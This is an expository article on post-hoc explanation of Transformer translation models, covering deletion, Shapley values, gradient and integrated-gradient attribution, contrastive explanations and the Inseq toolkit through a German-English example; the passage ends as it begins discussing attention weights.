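# Explaining Transformer translation models after training: attribution to input words, internal representations and training examples

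## How a Transformer translates, and three ways to ask why

A Transformer translation model is a neural network that reads a sentence in one language and writes a sentence in another, one word or piece of a word at a time. It learns from example translations, often millions of them, and stores what it learns as numerical weights that people cannot read as a list of rules. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model's behaviour, computed after training from a model that was not designed to provide one. Researchers have asked three questions about these models: which input words an output word depended on, what the model's internal states hold and do, and which training examples shaped the output.

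### The encoder-decoder Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system. Most neural translators before it worked through a sentence position by position, so information from a distant word had to pass through many intermediate steps and could be lost. The Transformer uses attention to connect all positions directly. The paper's larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above any earlier system. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human reference translation.

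The German sentence *Ich habe den Vertrag gestern unterschrieben* means *I signed the contract yesterday*. Word for word, it reads "I have the contract yesterday signed", so the model has to put the translation of the last German word second in the English sentence.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that it reads and writes as single units. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. A long word such as *unterschrieben* might well be split into several tokens, but the example uses one token per word to keep it simple. For each token, the model looks up a vector (512 numbers in the base model) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence.

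These vectors enter the encoder, a stack of six layers. Each layer begins with self-attention, in which every position gathers information from all positions of the source sentence, the sentence to translate. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of all positions, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In matrix form, with $d_k$ for the length of a key vector:

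$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax function converts the scores into weights. Each layer runs eight of these calculations in parallel. They are called attention heads, and each has its own matrices, so one head could link *den* to *Vertrag* while another links *habe* to *unterschrieben*. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The encoder outputs one vector per source token, but the vector at *Vertrag* also carries information about the other words. This makes it hard to justify treating attention to that position as attention to that word.

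Every attention step and every feed-forward step has a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output. If the input is the vector $x$, the result is $x+\text{Sublayer}(x)$, which the model then rescales. Information can therefore bypass a step, and an explanation based only on what attention gathered will miss it.

The decoder writes the translation. Its six layers resemble the encoder's, with two differences. First, a mask blocks later positions, so self-attention covers only the target prefix, the part of the translation the model has already produced. Second, each layer has a cross-attention step between self-attention and the feed-forward network. The query comes from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder's output, which lets the decoder draw on the German sentence. After the last layer, a matrix turns the decoder's vector into a score for every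 token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the decoder again.

Written $\mathbf{x}=(x_1,\dots,x_J)$ for the source and $\mathbf{y}=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ for the translation, with $\mathbf{y}_{<t}$ for the prefix before step $t$, the probability of a whole translation is a product:

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid\mathbf{y}_{<t},\mathbf{x})$$

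The probability of the example translation is the probability of *I* given the German sentence, times the probability of *signed* given the German sentence and *I*, and so on through *yesterday* and a marker that ends the sentence. Training adjusts the weights to make this probability as high as possible for the human translations in the training corpus.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the same machinery in a way that makes predictions easier to explain. Every attention head and feed-forward network adds its output to a running vector, so the next token's score is the sum of contributions from the vector that entered the stack, each head and each feed-forward network. This makes it possible to calculate how much a given head added to the score of *contract*. However, the sum leaves out indirect effects.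 A head in layer two may add almost nothing to the score directly but still matter a great deal because a head in layer five uses its output.

### Language models that translate

Many current systems have no separate encoder. They use a decoder-only language model, the type behind most chatbots, which receives an instruction to translate and the source sentence as one text and continues that text with the translation. The product formula still holds, but the source and prefix now lie in a single sequence, and the same self-attention mechanism covers both. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts explanation methods by architecture, identifies cross-attention as the place to trace information from encoder to decoder. Decoder-only models have no cross-attention, so anyone explaining one has to mark which positions hold the source and which hold the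 translation. The instruction is also an input, and part of the translation can be attributed to it.

The yearly WMT competition shows how common this design has become. For *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers prompted every language model with plain instructions and no worked examples. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a refinement prompt to generate candidate translations one after another from a language model, then has language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote. If the word *contract* appears in the final text of such a system, it is there partly because of its probability in one run and partly because of the later vote, and an attribution to input words covers only the run.

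The question about training data changes too. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a system built on Qwen3-14B-Base, a general language model. Its developers used continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from other models, so sentence pairs are only part of what shaped it.

### Three questions about the word "contract"

Suppose an encoder-decoder model has written *I signed the* and now gives *contract* the highest probability.

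Input attribution gives each source token and each prefix token a score for its contribution to that prediction. *Vertrag* is the obvious candidate for a high score, but it can also mean *treaty*. A private person is more likely to sign a contract than a treaty, so *Ich* and *unterschrieben* may also have helped the model choose *contract*. The English prefix may have helped too, since many English speakers would guess *contract* after *I signed the* without seeing the German.

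The question about internal states is about the vectors that the layers compute, called internal representations, and the components that compute them, such as heads, neurons and whole layers. For example, we can ask whether the vector at *Vertrag* encodes that the word is a singular noun, or which head carried the word's meaning into the decoder.

Training-data attribution gives each training sentence pair a score for its contribution to the output. A model trained mainly on parliamentary debates about European treaties might tend to output *treaty*, and a few hundred pairs from commercial correspondence might reverse that tendency.

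This division has two main sources, which do not quite agree. Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* covers explanation methods for machine learning in general. In an earlier edition, the chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* classifies methods by what they return, which can be a summary for each input feature (as numbers or a plot), model internals such as learned weights, data points, or a simpler model that imitates the original. In the third edition, dated March 2025 on its Leanpub page, the chapter *Methods Overview* instead classifies methods by whether they explain a model after training or rely on one that is interpretable by design, whether they need access to the model's internals, and whether they explain one prediction or average behaviour.

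Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish feature attribution, component attribution and data attribution. Three research communities developed these largely apart, each with its own vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues argue that all of them look for the same kind of object, a function that assigns scores to the parts of something for a given output, and that the methods rely on the same techniques: perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. A perturbation changes something and records the effect. A gradient gives the rate at which the output would respond to a very small change. A linear approximation replaces the model with a weighted sum and uses the weights as scores. Applied to *contract*, their scheme looks like this:

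| Technique | Input tokens | Components | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Delete *Vertrag* and run the model again | Overwrite the output of one attention head during the run | Take out one sentence pair and train the model again |
| Gradient | Differentiate the score of *contract* with respect to the vector for *Vertrag* | Differentiate the score with respect to the head's output, then multiply by the planned change | Compare the weight change that a training pair calls for with the one that the test sentence calls for |
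| Linear approximation | Fit a weighted sum to many runs with different words missing | Fit a weighted sum to many runs with different components switched off | Fit a weighted sum to many trainings on different parts of the corpus |

The cells in a row share the same logic but require very different amounts of computing time. Deleting each of the six German words in turn takes six extra runs, which finish in seconds. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model on about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, which took about twelve hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. Removing each pair in turn and retraining would take that machine roughly six thousand years. Researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example without retraining.

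Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that feature, data and component attribution have succeeded as separate fields and should stay separate. On this view, feature attribution is more naturally compared with models that are interpretable by design, data attribution with methods for selecting training data, and component attribution with methods for shrinking networks. They partly agree, and they also accept that some methods fit none of the three techniques. Their stronger point is that the three kinds of attribution complement one another. For example, scores for input features may not reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while component attribution finds neurons that encode it.

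The two classifications differ on data points. Molnar's category covers existing examples and newly invented ones, including counterfactual explanations, which change an input until the prediction changes. For example, replacing *Vertrag* with *Brief* should make the model write *letter*. The new sentence, *Ich habe den Brief gestern unterschrieben*, is a data point in Molnar's sense, but it shows how the output depends on the input, not which sentences the model learned from. The chapter on influential instances in Molnar's third edition is closer to training-data attribution because it covers how much one training example mattered for a given prediction.

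Zhang and colleagues ask what a component inside the model contributes to an output. One can also ask what a representation contains, and the answers may differ. The vector at *Vertrag* very likely records that the German noun is masculine, because the form of *den* depends on it. English doesn't need this information, so changing that part of the vector might leave *contract* unchanged. The primer by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues makes this its main distinction, separating methods that locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction from methods that decode what representations store. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as gender from internal vectors, is a decoding method, and its success does not establish that the translation used the property.

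### Explanations after training and explanations by design

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe two schools. The intrinsic school holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and builds the explanation into the architecture. The post-hoc school holds that other models can be explained too, though it may be hard, and values methods that work on any model people already use. Madsen and colleagues find few successes in either school. Post-hoc importance scores often contradict one another, and how well they reflect the model varies with the model and the task. Built-in explanations usually cover only one part of a network.

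Attention is their example of that last problem. Ferrando (2021), in *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, still listed attention among the inherently interpretable approaches but noted the criticism of it. Attention is a weighted average, so its weights show how much each vector contributed. In the older translation models that Madsen and colleagues discuss, a recurrent network had blended the words before attention reached them, so the weights may not reflect how important each word was. A Transformer's encoder also blends the words. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned greater interpretability as a possible side benefit of attention, but they designed it to translate. An explanation drawn from attention weights after training is best treated as post-hoc, with no special reason to assume it is right.

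*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a newer general language model designed to be explainable. It was trained to route its predictions through concepts that people can name. The company reports all three kinds of explanation, covering the input tokens that affected an output, the concepts that contributed to it, and training data. For training data, however, the model retrieves the text that the output most resembles, which is no evidence that the text influenced the output. Part of each internal state also remains outside the concepts. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for DeepSeek 7B, which used about twice Steerling's training compute, and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, which used about four times Steerling's. None of the seven tests translation. Post-hoc explanation remains the main option for the translation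 models that people use.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A chart that connects *contract* to *Vertrag* with a thick line is plausible because a bilingual reader would draw the same line, but it is unfaithful if the model relied mostly on *signed the*.

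Jacovi and Goldberg also give a fictional example of an explanation that is useful but not faithful. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation, because that measures plausibility. The tests should not use human labels of the correct answer either, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions too. They apply the same tests to models with built-in explanations, because the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be verified.

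Nobody can check an explanation directly against the model's true reasoning, so tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the existing tests. Some tests assume that two models that make the same predictions reason the same way, so an explanation method should give the same explanations for both. Others assume that when a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning is also similar. Tests that delete highlighted words assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

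The example sentence shows how the independence assumption could fail. Suppose that either *Vertrag* or *signed the* alone would be enough to produce *contract*. Deleting just one of them would then change little, and someone who tested only single deletions would conclude that neither mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption. They also expect every method to be unfaithful in some cases, because an explanation simplifies and so must lose information. Simply calling a method "unfaithful" is therefore not very useful, and they recommend asking how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input.

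In translation, the two properties can conflict. Researchers have often graded explanations against word alignments, in which human annotators mark which source word corresponds to which target word. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, warn that resembling a human alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

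### Why translation is harder to explain than classification

A classifier that sorts film reviews into good and bad makes one decision about each text, so an explanation needs one score per word. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, point out that a translation model makes a chain of decisions, and that the importance of a source word changes from one decision to the next. Even the short example therefore needs a table of thirty scores, one for each pairing of its five English words with its six German words. The prefix adds none for *I*, one for *signed*, two for *the*, three for *contract* and four for *yesterday*, which brings the total to forty.

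Each decision also depends on the earlier ones. If the model had opened with *Yesterday*, it would have reached *contract* with a different prefix, and the scores would be different even though the German sentence and the English word were the same. So anyone who explains a translation must first choose which translation to explain. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed scores for human reference translations and, separately, for the model's own output. Scores for a reference translation apply to words that the model might never have chosen.

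Every prediction after the opening word draws on both the source and the prefix. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) wrote in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* that no earlier work had explicitly measured how much each contributed. In 2022, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues observed that most studies still analysed only source words. An explanation needs to include the prefix, but this makes the scores harder to interpret, because the model produced the prefix from the source. A low score for *Vertrag* beside a high score for *signed* would not mean that the German sentence hardly mattered to *contract*, since *signed* itself came from *unterschrieben*.

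## Scoring input words by gradients and by deletion

Input attribution can treat a translation model as a function that takes the embeddings of the source and prefix tokens, which are the vectors the model looks up for them, and returns the probability of the next token. To score a token, a researcher changes its part of the input and records how the output changes, or estimates that change with calculus. Unlike scores based on attention weights, this requires no assumptions about what the layers in between do. The example is again the prediction of *contract* after the prefix *I signed the*.

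### Deleting one word at a time

The most direct method is to delete a source token, keep the prefix as it was, and run the model again. The score is the drop in log-probability:

$$S_{\text{del}}(x_i)=\log P(y_t\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}_{<t})-\log P(y_t\mid\mathbf{x}_{\neg i},\mathbf{y}_{<t})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{\neg i}$ is the source sentence without token $x_i$. Suppose the model gives *contract* a probability of 0.80 with the full sentence, 0.05 without *Vertrag* and 0.72 without *den*. Then *Vertrag* scores ln(0.80/0.05) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77, and *den* scores ln(0.80/0.72) ≈ 0.11. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so any sixteenfold fall scores 2.77. A negative score means the word was making *contract* less likely. The same calculation works for prefix tokens.

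A deletion score is the exact difference between two model outputs, but that difference may not measure the importance of the deleted word. Deleting *Vertrag* from *Ich habe den Vertrag gestern unterschrieben* (*I signed the contract yesterday*) leaves *Ich habe den gestern unterschrieben* (*I signed that one yesterday*), which is still grammatical, but *den* has changed from an article to a pronoun. The score may therefore also reflect the changed role of *den*.

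Occlusion keeps the token's position but blanks out its content, usually by replacing the embedding with zeros. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) tested deletion and occlusion on a Chinese-to-English Transformer, and also replaced words with others of the same part of speech. Deletion damaged the translations most and replacement least. A word's removal score therefore depends partly on the removal method.

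### Redundant words and Shapley values

Deleting one clue at a time understates the effect of redundant clues. Suppose that for a different model either *Vertrag* or *signed the* is enough, so that the probability of *contract* is 0.80 with both present, 0.78 with either one missing and 0.05 with both missing. Each single deletion then scores only 0.03, although deleting both scores 2.77. If a model instead needs both clues, each single deletion scores nearly 2.77, and the scores add up to about twice the effect of deleting both.

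The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, takes such combinations into account. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the calculation measures how much a feature adds to every possible subset of the other features and then combines the results. With $N$ for the set of $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, token $i$ receives:

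$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

This equals the token's average gain over all possible orders of adding the tokens. In the redundant example, adding *Vertrag* first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.78, a gain of 2.75 in log-probability. Adding it second raises the probability from 0.78 to 0.80, a gain of 0.03. The average is 1.39. The prefix words also get 1.39, and the two scores add up to 2.77, the total gain from adding both.

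The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of tokens. Six source tokens and three prefix tokens have 512 subsets, each requiring a separate model run, whereas deleting tokens one at a time takes only nine extra runs. Thirty tokens have more than a billion subsets. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes faster approximations, such as randomly sampling feature combinations and KernelSHAP, which estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. Even so, Nourbakhsh and colleagues left many perturbation methods out of their comparison because running them on whole datasets would have taken too long.

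Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used results from game theory to show that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the values still depend on how one turns a feature off. Some researchers retrain the model without the feature, others average over the values it might have had, and others switch it to a fixed baseline. Calculating Shapley values for a sentence also involves running the model on subsets of its words, many of which are fragments such as *habe gestern*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspected that Shapley scores could contain artefacts because the calculation uses inputs unlike anything in the network's training data.

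### Gradients and the step from vector to score

A gradient gives a score for every token without repeated runs. After one run of the model, backpropagation (the procedure that also computes the updates during training) calculates how steeply the output would rise or fall with each number in each embedding:

$$g(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i}\,q(y_t\mid\mathbf{x})$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for *contract*, which can be its probability, log-probability or raw score before the softmax. For an embedding of 512 numbers, the gradient also has 512 numbers, so the method has to combine them into one score for *Vertrag*.

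Saliency uses the size of the gradient. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, add up the absolute values, which gives the L1 norm. Nourbakhsh and colleagues take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Either way, the score cannot be negative. It measures how strongly the output would change in response to a tiny shift in the vector for *Vertrag*. Such a shift doesn't turn *Vertrag* into another German word, so saliency doesn't measure the effect of any edit a person could make to the sentence.

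Input times gradient multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$S_{G\times I}(x_i)=g(x_i)\cdot x_i=\sum_{d}g_{d}(x_i)\,x_{i,d}$$

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) derived this score for translation in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. They treated the embedding lookup as multiplication by a vector that has a 1 for the input word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The score is the gradient of the output with respect to that 1, which is the rate at which the output would change if one scaled the word's embedding slightly up or down. If the output were a linear function of the embedding, the score would equal the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros, so one can read it as a quick estimate of occlusion.

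In an invented two-dimensional example, the gradient for *gestern* is (0.3, −0.4) and its embedding is (0.5, 1.0). The products are 0.15 and −0.40, and their sum, −0.25, indicates that *gestern* counts slightly against *contract*. The L2 norm of the products is 0.43 and would be the same if both signs were reversed, so it does not show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. The sum keeps the sign but allows cancellation. Products of 0.40 and −0.40 would give a score of zero to a word that affects the output through both dimensions.

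Nourbakhsh and colleagues always got better results with the L2 norm than with averaging. But the norm, unlike averaging, discards the sign, so a high score in their maps does not show that an input word supported the predicted word.

All gradient scores are unreliable where the output has become flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$. A similar problem occurs when a translation model is very confident. The slope of a token's softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own raw score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 when $p$ is 0.80 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. The gradients of the probability can therefore be tiny for the very words that made the model confident.

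Ding and colleagues addressed this with SmoothGrad, a method from image recognition. They repeatedly added random noise to the embeddings, computed the gradient each time and averaged the results. The average covers a neighbourhood of the sentence instead of a single point, but it is still a local measure.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own solution was to collect gradients all the way from an uninformative input to the real one. Integrated gradients needs a baseline $\mathbf{x}'$, which for text is usually a sequence of zero embeddings. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input $\mathbf{x}$ and adds up the gradients along the way. For input dimension $j$ and model output $F$:

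$$\text{IG}_j(\mathbf{x})=(x_j-x'_j)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\bigl(\mathbf{x}'+\alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha=0$ the model receives the baseline, at $\alpha=0.5$ every embedding is halfway to its real value, and at $\alpha=1$ the model receives the actual sentence. For the one-variable function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

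This exact accounting holds in general and is known as completeness:

$$\sum_j \text{IG}_j(\mathbf{x})=F(\mathbf{x})-F(\mathbf{x}')$$

Adding up the scores of the dimensions that belong to *Vertrag* gives the word's share of the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted two networks with identical outputs for every input to receive identical scores, which integrated gradients ensures. Other paths from baseline to input would keep both properties, but the team chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two variables that play exactly the same role.

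The baseline matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up practically the whole prediction. He and colleagues, who applied the method to Transformers, set the source embeddings to zero and left the prefix in place. The prefix alone may already favour *contract*, though. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability is 0.15 with a blank source and 0.80 with the real one. The source words then share 0.65 between them:

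| Source token | Share of the 0.65 |
|---|---|
| *Ich* | 0.06 |
| *habe* | 0.00 |
| *den* | 0.01 |
| *Vertrag* | 0.52 |
| *gestern* | −0.03 |
| *unterschrieben* | 0.09 |

The score of 0.52 for *Vertrag* is the word's share of the difference from a baseline, not an estimate of the effect of removing it. In the deletion example, removing *Vertrag* lowered the probability by 0.75, and both figures can be correct for the same model. The table does not cover the other 0.15 of the probability. Explaining it would require attributing the prediction to the prefix as well.

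Completeness also depends on adding the values across dimensions with their signs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead took the L2 norm of integrated gradients, as they did for the other gradient methods. Their scores can still rank the words, but they no longer add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline.

A zero embedding is not a word, and no translation model receives a sentence of zeros in normal use. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents no importance. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the scores to within 5% of the right total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an older, recurrent translation model because its output was so far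 from linear. When that model translated *good morning ladies and gentlemen* into German, *und* got most of its score from *and*, and *Morgen* from *morning*. Another group, He and colleagues, settled on 300 steps. For a sentence as short as the running example, deleting each token in turn takes less computation.

He and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with single-word occlusion. They ranked source words by how much BLEU fell when they masked each word alone, ranked them again by integrated gradients, and then masked the top words from each list. When they masked only one word, the occlusion ranking did more damage to the translation, as expected, because it was based on that same measurement. When they masked two or more, the integrated gradients ranking did more damage, which is evidence that interactions between words matter in real translation models. The occlusion ranking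 also had the advantage of using human reference translations, which integrated gradients did not need.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the entire change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each variable one half, because the output rises only once both variables have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". When a translation depends on two input words together, the choice of method can therefore determine whether one or both words get credit.

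### Why "contract" and not "treaty"

So far every score has concerned the probability of *contract* against the whole vocabulary. To make *contract* likely, a model has to rule out verbs, plural nouns, names and thousands of unsuitable singular nouns, and the evidence for all these decisions ends up in one score. Yin and Neubig proposed naming an alternative, which they call the foil, and explaining the difference between the two. The contrastive version of a removal score is:

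$$S^{*}(x_i)=\bigl[q(y_t\mid\mathbf{x})-q(y_t\mid\mathbf{x}_{\neg i})\bigr]-\bigl[q(y_f\mid\mathbf{x})-q(y_f\mid\mathbf{x}_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

with $y_t$ for the chosen token and $y_f$ for the foil. For gradient methods, one differentiates $q(y_t)-q(y_f)$ in place of $q(y_t)$ and then proceeds as before.

The next table extends the invented deletion example to *treaty*.

| Deleted word | p(*contract*) | p(*treaty*) | Plain score for *contract* | Score for *contract* against *treaty* |
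|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.10 | | |
| *Vertrag* | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.77 | −0.22 |
| *Ich* | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| *den* | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

*Vertrag* has by far the highest plain score, but it supports both English words and even favours *treaty* slightly. The choice between them depends on *Ich*. Without it, the odds in favour of *contract* fall from 8:1 to 2:1. The plain score is about why the model wrote *contract* at all, and the contrastive score is about why it wrote *contract* rather than *treaty*, so neither column is more correct. With *letter* as the foil, *Vertrag* would presumably have the highest contrastive score. A contrastive score therefore means little unless the foil is stated, and it is most useful when the model could plausibly have chosen that foil.

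Yin and Neubig give five examples from an English-to-French model. In one, the model translated *your* in *You cannot bring your dog here* as the formal *votre*. The plain explanation highlighted only English words, which cannot explain the formality. With the informal *ton* as the foil, the explanation highlighted *Vous* and *pouvez* in the French prefix, both of which are in the polite form. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't establish how often the method helps.

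Their larger experiment used English language models and sentences in which a grammatical rule determines the right word. They checked whether the word that the rule depends on received a high score, using a measure that equals 1 if this word always ranks first. For pronouns that must match the gender of an earlier noun, contrast raised the measure for input times gradient in GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. For nouns that must agree with the word directly before them, contrast lowered it from 0.98 to 0.60. Without contrast, input times gradient often gives the top score to the preceding token whether or not the rule depends on it, and in the second case the rule did. Contrast helped more when the deciding word was further away.

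### Explaining a translator from its outputs alone

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, and scoring by deletion requires at least its output probabilities. A commercial translation service may provide only the finished translation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) developed a four-step method for this situation in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*.

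1. A separate neural network, a variational autoencoder, converts the source sentence into a vector, adds random noise and converts the result back into text. This produces similar sentences. For example, *Students said they looked forward to his class* becomes *Producers said they looked forward to his cities*.
2. The translation system translates every variant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used 100 variants per sentence.
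3. For each word $y_j$ of the original translation, a logistic regression predicts whether the word appears in a variant's translation $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$, given which of the original source words survive in the variant $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$.
4. An optimisation program groups source and target words that depend strongly on one another, taking account of how uncertain each estimate is.

The regression in the third step is:

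$$P(y_j\in\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}})=\sigma\bigl(\boldsymbol{\theta}_j^{\top}\phi_{\mathbf{x}}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})\bigr)$$

The vector $\phi_{\mathbf{x}}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$ has a 1 for each original source word still present and a 0 for each one missing, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Each weight in $\boldsymbol{\theta}_j$ is the score of one source word, an estimate of how much the word's presence raises the log-odds that $y_j$ appears somewhere in the translation.

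The system writes a new translation each time, so the prefix can change. The regression can therefore capture the indirect effect of *unterschrieben* on *contract* through *signed*, which a deletion score with a fixed prefix leaves out.

The method needs only translations, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could apply it to Microsoft's Azure service and even to a human translator. They also built a test with a known answer. They took about 6,000 English-French pairs in which the French used informal forms such as *tu*, added *However* to the start of the English side, and trained a model on these and a million pairs without *however*. The model translated *However, you might think this is good* with *tu*, and the method found that *tu* depended strongly on *however*. When they removed *however*, the model switched to the formal register, which confirms the explanation.

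The word "causal" in the paper's title needs some care all the same. The researchers do intervene on the input, but the autoencoder often changes several words at once. If *Vertrag* and *unterschrieben* tend to disappear together, 100 variants may not be enough to separate their effects. The regression also adds up one weight per word, so it has no term for two words that matter only in combination. And with a lot of noise, the variants stop being sentences. One of the published examples is *What having they: visit to his language?*

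### Inseq

Most of these methods are available in *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a Python library that works with the encoder-decoder and decoder-only models in the widely used Transformers library. The user chooses a model and an attribution method and enters a source sentence. Inseq has the model translate the sentence, or accepts a translation from the user, and then computes scores for each target token in turn. It produces one table of scores for the source tokens and another for the prefix. Further settings combine the numbers within an embedding into one score and merge the pieces of a split word.

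The library covers saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered inputs. It also provides GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. Users can also attribute the model's preference for one token over another, as Yin and Neubig proposed. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) describes version 0.6.0, which can align two translations of different lengths for this comparison. In the paper's example, an English-to-Italian model chose the masculine article *il* over the feminine *la*, and the English word *manager* received a high score. The developers warn against using the scores in high-risk settings, and the library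 has no built-in test of whether a score is faithful.

A case study in the 2023 paper shows how much the choice of method can matter. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for *he*, *she* and *it*. Sarti and colleagues had a model translate the Turkish sentence for *He/She is a(n) ...* into English with 49 different occupations, and the model used *she* only five times. They compared the occupation word's score with how far the occupation's gender balance in US labour statistics departs from 50–50. Scores from saliency and input times gradient correlated weakly but significantly with this imbalance (0.25 and 0.22), while those from integrated gradients did not (0.09).

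When Sarti and colleagues compared *she* with *he*, the change in the pronoun's probability followed the share of women in the occupation more closely, with a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value. The sentences differ only in the occupation, so the variation in probability must come from that word. Yet none of the three methods gave the occupation word contrastive scores that correlated significantly with the share of women, possibly because they reduced every vector to its L2 norm. An occupation that pushes the model towards *she* can then receive the same score as one that pushes it equally hard towards *he*.

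## Tracing contributions through attention and layers

Deletion and gradient methods relate input words to an output word without examining the steps in between. Other methods use the attention weights, value vectors and sums formed by residual connections that a Transformer computes in those steps. Most need only one or two runs of the model. They differ mainly in how much of the model's arithmetic they take into account.

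### Attention weights and the vectors they multiply

When an encoder-decoder model predicts *contract*, each cross-attention head assigns a weight to every position of the German sentence. A weight of 0.7 at the position of *Vertrag* does not necessarily mean that 70% of the prediction came from that word. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) collects early warnings against treating attention weights as contributions. Koehn and Knowles found in 2017 that attention could "dramatically diverge" from word alignments, and Serrano and Smith concluded in 2019 that attention weights should not serve as the justification for a decision.

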